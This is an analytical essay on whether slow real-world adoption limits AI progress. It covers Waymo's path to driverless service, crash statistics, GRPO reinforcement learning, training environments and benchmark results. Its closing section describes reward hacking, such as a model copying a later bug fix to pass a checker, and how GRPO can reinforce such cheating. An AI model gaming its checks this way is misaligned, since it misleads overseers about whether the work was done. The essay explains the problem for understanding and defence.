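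*Should attention be all we need?* (2022) describes how the narrowing happened. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, first pushed aside other general-purpose methods. Transformers then spread across work on images and language, which had each relied on a different kind of network. This fits the charge of herding, but learning from raw data also reduced the need for expertise in each domain, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a step up the ladder of generality. Researchers may have converged on one design because they follow fashion or because it works very well, and we can't tell which from the convergence alone.

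The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor admit AI research is moving very fast by all metrics, and object only that conformity might one day stall it. The project accepts this as a possible risk for AI research, as for everything else. It overstates the concession, because in the passage it quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor grant only that the number of papers is growing. But they do hedge their argument about conformity, and a pattern across many fields is weak evidence that AI research in particular has slowed down.

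AI as Normal Technology later went further and suggested that AI researchers might be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms. It also said that many more fundamental research problems remain than its authors had realised, but it did not list them.

Herding would matter a great deal if strong AGI needs a new paradigm, but much less otherwise. Technologik expects today's systems to be especially good at exploiting existing paradigms in domains with plenty of clear feedback, and thinks this could still produce extremely fast progress. Technologik is less confident that these systems can come up with new paradigms, and expects researchers and AI agents to solve such problems together at first. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves leave open whether AI that does AI research could reduce herding somewhat. None of this supports inferring slow capability growth from slow adoption, since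 researchers could herd whether or not hospitals used their models.

### What would settle it

The field claim depends on how much real experience a model still needs after training elsewhere. In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan accepted that strong generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would count against the speed limit. Cotra proposed a test that ignores price, in which a small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is slow and expensive because it checks everything three times. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. As of April 2025, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would produce such an agent.

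He also agreed that a general personal assistant would be "a big shift" if it arrived in 2025 or 2026 and could send emails and book flights well enough that people wanted to use it. Its developers would have to solve half a dozen problems at once, including unreliability, missing context, cost and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message hijack an AI system. He would want to know how they had solved them all so quickly. If the assistant had needed corrections from millions of users to become that capable, though, its success would support the view that AI has to learn from use.

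The general claim depends on whose use of AI counts. Cotra fears that companies could build a flexible, robust learner almost entirely from simulations and their own use of AI, and only then deploy it in the outside world. People would then face abilities that ChatGPT hadn't prepared them for. She asked what Narayanan would think if internal company records showed staff deferring to AI across broad areas, with systems working at the level of team leads, making procurement decisions and moving large sums. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. The AI would still be learning from real work, but slow public adoption would no longer limit that learning.

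The companies would still have to pay for all this. Cotra thinks they put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested, while Narayanan thinks they have had to do much more product work than they hoped. If investors lose patience before the revenue arrives, slow adoption could hold back even a model that needed no data from its users.

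## Why did self-driving cars take so long?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of AI that has to learn from use is the self-driving car. Waymo, which has taken driverless taxis furthest, began as a Google project in 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor put the development time at over two decades, which includes earlier research. Second Thoughts also traces Waymo's origins back about 20 years.

### Two routes to a driverless car

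Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. Developers almost always had trained operators behind the wheel, ready to take over. A car first drove on public roads without an operator in Austin in 2015, but driverless operation remained small-scale for years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports only 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020, all around Phoenix on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour. In 2019 alone, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in the same area with operators on board.

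Growth since then has been much faster. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that Waymo began fully autonomous rides in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024, and was in 15 American cities by November 2026. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. By 2026 it gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they add about 50 million each quarter.

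Tesla instead sells cars with driver-assistance software to ordinary customers, who have to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. It uses data from those cars to improve the software, so the amount of data it collects grows with its sales. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most crash reports for this kind of assistance involve Teslas, which it attributes more to the size of the fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

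Tesla now competes with Waymo for robotaxi passengers, but Waymo reached large-scale driverless service first, with far fewer cars. If the main shortage had been ordinary driving data, Tesla should have won easily. The comparison is imperfect because the companies also build different cars. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's latest design has 13 cameras, four lidars (which measure distance with lasers) and six radars, according to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*. Still, the comparison suggests that the situations the cars encounter, and how engineers use that experience, matter more than the number of miles driven.

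### Drive, fail, retrain, drive more

Each round of development starts with cars on the road recording what happens around them. Most of these recordings are routine and do little to improve the software. Engineers look for the moments when a car made a mistake, hesitated or needed help, and use them to retrain the software and test the next version. If that version does well enough, the company and its regulators allow the cars onto more streets or let them run without a human operator on board. The cars then encounter events too rare to have come up before, and the next round begins.

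Scale matters because of rare events. An event that happens once in ten million miles had less than a one in a hundred chance of occurring during Waymo's first 65,000 driverless miles around Phoenix. At its mid-2026 pace, the fleet encounters such an event about five times a quarter.

Some failures appear only when there are many cars. Second Thoughts describes Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot set aside for idling and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Others appear when cars start driving on new kinds of road. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash*, describes the recall of about 4,000 Waymo cars after some drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, or between cones marking closed lanes in San Francisco. Sullivan calls this a ridiculous engineering failure, because construction is common on highways.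 He has a point, and a problem discovered on the road doesn't show that deployment was necessary if the company could have found it earlier by testing.

Waymo's cars can also request information from a human agent when their software has trouble interpreting a situation. Waymo says this remote assistance helped it expand safely. The company could put the software into service before it could handle every situation on its own, and engineers learned from each request where it needed improvement.

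### How many miles prove a car safe?

Counting deaths is the obvious way to find out whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver, but it takes many miles of driving because deaths are rare. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was lower.

Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *F*, the fleet has to drive so far that a car with rate *F* would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

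(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *F*

With a fatality rate *F* of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 2.996 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles would be enough only if there were no deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for imperfect vehicles, one death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and three raise it to about 710 million. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, with about 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate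 when crashes are few. The 275 million figure doesn't depend on that approximation.

At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July 2026. But the company says it still hasn't driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it reports fatal crashes together with those causing serious injuries. The national death rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and rural highways, while Waymo's taxis drive mostly on city streets.

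Waymo expanded without waiting for this proof. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison with human drivers that covered 7.1 million driverless miles, under 3% of RAND's 275 million. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver by then. It relied instead on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by tests, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. So the need to drive 275 million miles, which only a large service can do, can't be what held Waymo up.

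### What the crash record shows

Injury rates take far fewer miles to measure than death rates. Human driving leads to 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no injuries would need to drive only about 4 million miles to show that its rate is lower. Waymo has had injury crashes, but it has now driven far enough to compare its rate with that of human drivers.

Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo's own researchers did much of the work behind these comparisons. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided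 crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, checked the record independently. Operators of driverless cars must report even a scrape, which human drivers often don't, so researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have had to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that these made up 22% of the 736 crashes examined from several companies. Driverless Waymos had 64 of them over about 50 million miles. Auto Service World's *How many fewer crashes robotaxis had than human drivers* puts the resulting crash rate at 68% below that of human drivers.

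The results vary by city. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, perhaps because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. By Waymo's measure of injuries, San Francisco had the largest reduction, at 90%. Both could be right because the two measures count different crashes, but the gap is a reason not to treat any one percentage as exact.

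Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared with people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment doesn't explain most of the difference. There is now strong evidence that Waymo has a lower injury rate than the average driver on the streets where it operates. The evidence for freeways is much more limited, because Waymo has driven few miles there and leaves them out of its main comparison.

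### How quickly can driving grow?

A simple model shows how much time it costs when safety limits the growth of each round. Suppose a company starts with *N*₀ miles per round and each round, lasting time *t*, allows it to multiply its driving by *k*. After *m* rounds it drives *N*₀ × *k*^*m* miles, so reaching *N* takes

*t* × ln(*N* / *N*₀) / ln(*k*)

The table gives the time for a 100,000-fold increase, roughly the step from a thousand miles per round to a hundred million.

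| Growth allowed each round | Yearly rounds | Six-month rounds | Monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17 years | 8 years | 17 months |
| 4 times | 8 years | 4 years | 8 months |
| 10 times | 5 years | 2.5 years | 5 months |

A head start helps less than one might expect. If the number of miles driven doubles each round, starting with twice as many saves only one round, while halving the length of each round halves the whole wait.

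Waymo's actual growth falls between the first two rows. Its driverless mileage rose from about 37,000 miles a year (65,000 over 21 months) to roughly 200 million a year by mid-2026. That is about a 5,400-fold increase in six and a half years, or a little under fourfold a year.

Growth has since slowed. Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold between May 2023 and May 2024, and fivefold again by April 2025, but only about doubled in the following year. Its total mileage rose from 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), to 170.7 million in December. Waymo added about 44 million miles in that quarter and only slightly more, about 50 million, in each of the next two.

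Waymo's injury rate remains far below that of human drivers, so learning to drive probably isn't the main reason for the slowdown. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that ridership in California was sluggish over the summer before a record September, and that nearly half of the miles carried no passenger. The Los Angeles Times reports that drivers complain about robotaxis filling public charging stations in San Diego, where some officials want more say over where the taxis go. Los Angeles airport has said it will integrate Waymo's taxis only after it finishes a passenger train that is years behind schedule.

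### Where the years went

Until about 2019, most of the time seems to have gone into making a car that could drive itself. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, an average of under 200,000 a year. Safety limited this testing less than it would later limit driverless service, because every car had a trained operator, and Google could have afforded many more cars and operators. But more driving would probably have done little to improve the software of the time. During those years, deep learning transformed how computers recognise images, and that change came largely from outside the car industry. So what looks like a slow feedback loop may partly have been a wait for better methods to be invented, which has little to do with adoption.

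From 2020, more of the time went into proving the cars were safe, getting permission and building fleets. Semafor attributes the slow commercial roll-out to Google's caution. It also cites a 2017 RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting for much better ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. If so, some of the delay was a choice about acceptable risk, and a society with other priorities could have chosen differently. But permission depends on public opinion as well as statistical evidence, and people notice crashes more than crash rates. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, even though its crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023.

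These periods overlap, because engineers have to return to the first problem when they face a new kind of road or weather. None of the cities in Waymo's safety comparison has much snow. But expansion has become much faster on familiar kinds of road. Waymo took about a decade to run a small driverless service in one area, then opened in San Diego, Tampa, Las Vegas and Denver at around the same time in 2026. In Atlanta, one of its newer markets, its injury crash rate over 8.6 million miles is 87% below the human rate. Much of what the software learned in Phoenix and San Francisco evidently works in other cities.

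### What simulators can replace

Simulation can shorten a round and let engineers learn more from each rare event. After a car encounters a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, engineers can replay the scene with a faster pedestrian, a wet road or a different van, and test every new version of the software on all the variations. Learned world models, neural networks trained to predict how a scene will develop, could produce these variations without engineers building each one by hand.

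Simulation can also supply some of the evidence of safety. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The results are useful for judging known kinds of crash, but the simulation couldn't include a mistake that only a computer would make.

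*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* tries to replace billions of miles of driving with 118 chosen test cases of 15 seconds each. The method weights each case and converts the passes and failures into an estimated accident rate. The estimate can only be as good as the choice of cases and weights, which requires knowing how often each kind of danger occurs on real roads.

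Researchers also hope to avoid the expense of human driving in each new city, as the title of *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) suggests. Waymo still starts with human drivers, and El Español expects them to map the streets first in its international expansion, which includes Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Simulators have replaced much of the repetitive driving, but companies still discover on real roads what their simulators left out.

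### The teenager

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a teenager who can drive passably after twenty hours of practice, which is about 500 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. By 2015, Google's fleet had driven 2,600 times as far and still needed human operators, so the difficulty cannot lie in driving itself.

People usually reply that a teenager already has years of experience of the world. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. She already knows that a child may run after a ball, and that a man waving both arms probably wants her to stop. In the twenty hours, she only has to learn to apply this knowledge to driving. Google's early software had to get nearly all of it from engineers or from driving data.

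But the speed limit might ease. If most of a driver's knowledge comes from outside driving, as the reply implies, a model might also learn much of what it needs from video, text and simulation, and then need far less practice on the road. A company starting today would probably need much less than two decades to build a capable car.

Faster learning would save less time on the later stages. Even if the software learned to drive in an afternoon, the company would still have to show that it was safe and pay for the cars. A teenager gets a licence after a short test, although new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Society accepts this partly because a teenager's bad habits are limited to one car. A fleet runs the same software everywhere, so a single error in handling closure signs can affect thousands of cars at once.

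### Which other work is like driving?

Driving combines several difficulties that most AI work doesn't have all at once. A mistake can't be undone, and it can kill someone who never agreed to take part. Rare cases account for much of the danger. A person supervising the car may have only a second or two to step in. And every increase in scale requires more vehicles.

Surgery, flying passengers and running a chemical plant look similar to driving, so it is reasonable to expect AI to move slowly from small trials to wide use in those fields. Prescribing drugs without a doctor shares most of the difficulties, though software can reach new patients without a fleet of vehicles. In such fields, a developer might get past the learning stage quickly and still spend years on trials and approval.

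Office work more often lets customers supervise a system while it improves, much as Tesla's customers do. A lawyer can take an hour to check a draft contract, and if she catches a mistake, she loses only time. A developer can therefore release an unreliable drafting tool to thousands of people who know its faults, and its use can grow tenfold in a month if they like it. At that rate, the growth shown in the table would take five months instead of five or more years. Office work becomes more like driving once the lawyer stops checking and lets the system file documents or move clients' money by itself.

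Programming and mathematics differ from driving even more when a computer can check the result. A failed attempt at a proof injures nobody, and a model can try again immediately. Driving shows that learning in the world can be very slow when practice is dangerous, but it gives little reason to expect the same delay when a developer can run a million failed attempts overnight.

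## How can a model improve without being used in the world?

Before anyone uses a model, a company can improve it by training it on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program checks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed. Researchers call this reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. It requires computing power, a supply of problems and a reliable checker, but no customers, so slow adoption doesn't directly limit it.

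One precedent is AlphaZero, a program that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with self-driving cars. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games. As it played against itself, training adjusted its neural network to better predict who would win from a given position and which moves a search of the possible continuations would favour. Nobody had to judge the games, because the rules determine who has won. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts the training time at four hours.

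Chess is unusually well suited to learning through self-play. A program that moves at random still wins some games against itself, so it has something to learn from at the start. Its opponent improves as it does, so the games never become too easy. In mathematics, by contrast, a program that produces random letters will practically never prove a theorem, so language models learn from human writing before they start to practise. Mathematics problems also don't get harder as the model improves, so somebody has to keep supplying harder ones.

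### Eight attempts at one problem

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a striking demonstration of this approach with a language model. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The "advantage" of answer *i* is then

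*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of rewards around the mean, is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. These figures follow the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of answers. Software that divides by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.

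Training then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To avoid changing the model too much at once, GRPO tracks the ratio *ρ* between an answer's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that wrote it. Each answer contributes

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

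to the quantity that training tries to increase, where "clip" keeps *ρ* between the two limits. Once a right answer has become 1 + *ε* times as likely, making it even likelier brings no further gain until the model writes a new batch. DeepSeek also applied a small penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

The advantages depend heavily on how hard the problem is for the model:

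| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success on a hard problem affects training much more than one success among many. If the model's eight answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

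Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that dividing gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the answers get the same mark. Without the division, a single right answer among eight would have an advantage of only 0.88, although a rare success may be the most useful one for training the model. GRPO also gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so a right answer reinforces its mistaken steps along with its good ones. The method relies on many attempts to average this out.

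### What DeepSeek's model learned

DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a base model, trained only to continue text, and skipped the usual step of showing it solutions written by people. The model had to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format, but nothing for reasoning in any particular way.

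The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each training step covered 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 different questions. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when taking the most common of several answers. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it more often checked earlier steps or tried a different approach.

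DeepSeek-R1-Zero was a poor product, however, because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version released for general use, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and on people's preferences. At first, this made it worse at mathematics. The first intermediate version scored 59.0% on AIME, and the final version reached 79.8% after more training.

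The gain on AIME didn't depend on anyone using the model, but it did depend on human knowledge, since the base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have picked up some reasoning from them. Some of the questions used to train DeepSeek-R1 to be more helpful, however, came from users who had agreed to share their data.

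### Where the tasks come from now

AI companies now train their models on far more than competition mathematics. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI, all from AI laboratories or the start-ups that supply them. Barber and Denain describe an industry that builds "environments", each made up of a simulated setting and the actions a model can take in it. A task adds an instruction and a grader that scores how well the model followed it.

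Mathematics hardly needs an environment. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known one, and if the model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can verify every step. In a typical programming task, the model gets a code repository with a bug and tests that fail until the bug is fixed. Since a repository is easy to set up, many coding environments contain just one task.

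Developers have to build more to train a model on office work. A company might build a copy of Excel and ask the model to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, then compare the result with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks. Other copies imitate a travel site, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, or a financial terminal, where it must calculate companies' growth rates. Barber and Denain's interviewees expect this kind of work to grow quickly and want longer tasks that involve several applications.

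If no program can check the result, another model can mark it against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for a legal memo might include identifying the relevant statute and mentioning the strongest counterargument. This extends the method to work that has no single correct answer, but the quality of the marks is limited by the rubric and the model applying it.

Simulated offices don't entirely remove the need for real use. One interviewee said that good task designers need to know how people use the software. The makers of products such as Salesforce and Slack know this about their own programs, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, can use its users' data to build training tasks. A laboratory can get this knowledge from existing software and its users before most firms adopt AI. For example, it could learn a lot about accounting software while hardly any accountants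 used its model.

### What practice costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a complex software engineering task occasionally costs $20,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good imitation of a complicated product like Slack can cost about $300,000. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared rights.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Actual spending may have been much lower. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expects the laboratories' spending to grow three to five times into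 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic spending less than $500 million. Investors still expect growth. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reports that Fleet, a two-year-old start-up that builds copies of popular apps, reached a valuation of $750 million.

These sums are small beside the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a task uses about $2,400 of computing over its lifetime, and concludes that saving money on the task is a false economy. The estimate assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, with the task reused five times. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also attributes the figure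 of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but the DeepSeek-R1 paper gives 16, which would reduce the estimate to $600. Even $600 is more than the cheapest tasks cost, so a badly made task could still waste more in computing than the developer saved on it.

Laboratories have more trouble finding good tasks than paying for them. They want problems that a model can solve occasionally, perhaps once in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a problem once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so they constantly need harder ones. One laboratory researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that developers have AI write the site without checking it carefully. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that building them depends heavily on human expertise. His company needs specialists in attacking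 AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited.

This limits the speed of training, and it is a separate limit from slow adoption. A laboratory can pay doctors to write tasks even when a hospital is reluctant to use AI. But the laboratory then misses whatever those doctors can't put into a task, such as how a particular hospital's staff work around its broken booking system.

### From 5% to nearly everything

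FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems for testing models. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set that September, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

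The two scores are not directly comparable because the problems changed. But if Tier 4 had about the same share of errors as the rest, the corrections would account for less than half of the rise, even if every error had lost the first models a point.

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the task is to find the rule that turns one pattern into another. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. The best of the 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026, though Opus 5 is a large commercial model and very different from the systems the teams entered.

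ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the patterns with small games. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%, so a low score can reflect inefficient play as well as failure. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so a model can beat the typical person and still score below 1.

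| Model | Tested by | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI-specific set-up | September 2026 | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The Decoder had reported 0.25% at launch. Progress was not steady in between. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and only 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

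The last two rows show how much the test set-up matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the other preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already criticized the standard set-up, reporting that similar settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Those settings also enabled it to finish all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard got past the first. Better memory during the test can therefore be mistaken for better training, though it can't explain Astra's lead over older models on the standard set-up.

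Some of the gains may also come from practice on this kind of test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it hasn't explained the jump in the model's score. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did well in a game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This would fit training on similar games, but we can't tell from the Witness results what data Anthropic used.

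AI companies don't disclose enough for anyone to credit these gains to one method. Larger base models, better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning during the test could all have contributed. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) argues that major gains in capability are coming from more computing power for reinforcement learning. ARC Prize (2025) instead emphasised the role of "refinement loops" in that year's progress. In these loops, a system repeatedly improves its own attempts at a solution, which it can do during the test without further training.

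The scores show that some capabilities can grow much faster than adoption, which has risen only gradually when measured in work hours. Customers provided money and perhaps some useful data, but the models became able to solve far harder mathematics problems before most workplaces had changed.

### Is the model learning anything new?

Critics object that this training may not teach a model new abilities. It could mainly "sharpen" the base model, making it more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring "pass@k", the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

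Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set, and training raises that chance to 60% on half of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. The model's average score rises from 5% to 30%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve nearly all of them, while the trained model would solve only half.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the average score on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share that the model could solve within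 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model was also fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained model produced. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did enable the base model to solve new problems. If the same holds for the largest models, practice alone can't take them far beyond what they learned from human writing, and they need another source of new knowledge.

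Sharpening can still make a great practical difference. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise the right answer. Improvements on each step also multiply when a task has many steps. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 20 steps, it will finish the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its chance to 95% per step, it will finish about 36% of the time, even though it may have learned no new step.

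The experiments also covered small open models and a modest amount of training. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that more training, or practice with many rounds of interaction with an environment, might work differently. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that more reinforcement learning does let models perform tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of computing during the test, but acknowledges that there is little data on how such training scales.

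Curriculum learning, which starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones, offers another answer to the objection. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues. Similarly, one person Barber and Denain interviewed said that problems a model never solves can become learnable after it has practised on others. But "never" usually means not in 64 or 128 attempts. The base model might still solve such a problem once in 10,000 attempts, so this experience doesn't refute the sharpening theory either.

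The theory is well supported for the models that Yue and colleagues tested, but it is still unclear whether it holds for the best models of late 2026. To repeat the test on GPT-6 Astra, researchers would need its base model, which OpenAI hasn't released.

### When the checker is wrong or missing

A model learns to satisfy the checker and may do so without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might search the repository's later history and copy the fix a programmer eventually wrote. Barber and Denain's interviewees said protection against reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, although they thought models had become less prone to it over the past year.

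GRPO can make the problem worse on hard tasks. If seven honest attempts fail and the eighth passes by cheating, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the table above. Developers therefore have to find the loophole before the model learns to rely on it, which one developer said takes "many many iterations". This work slows training, but developers can do it inside the laboratory.

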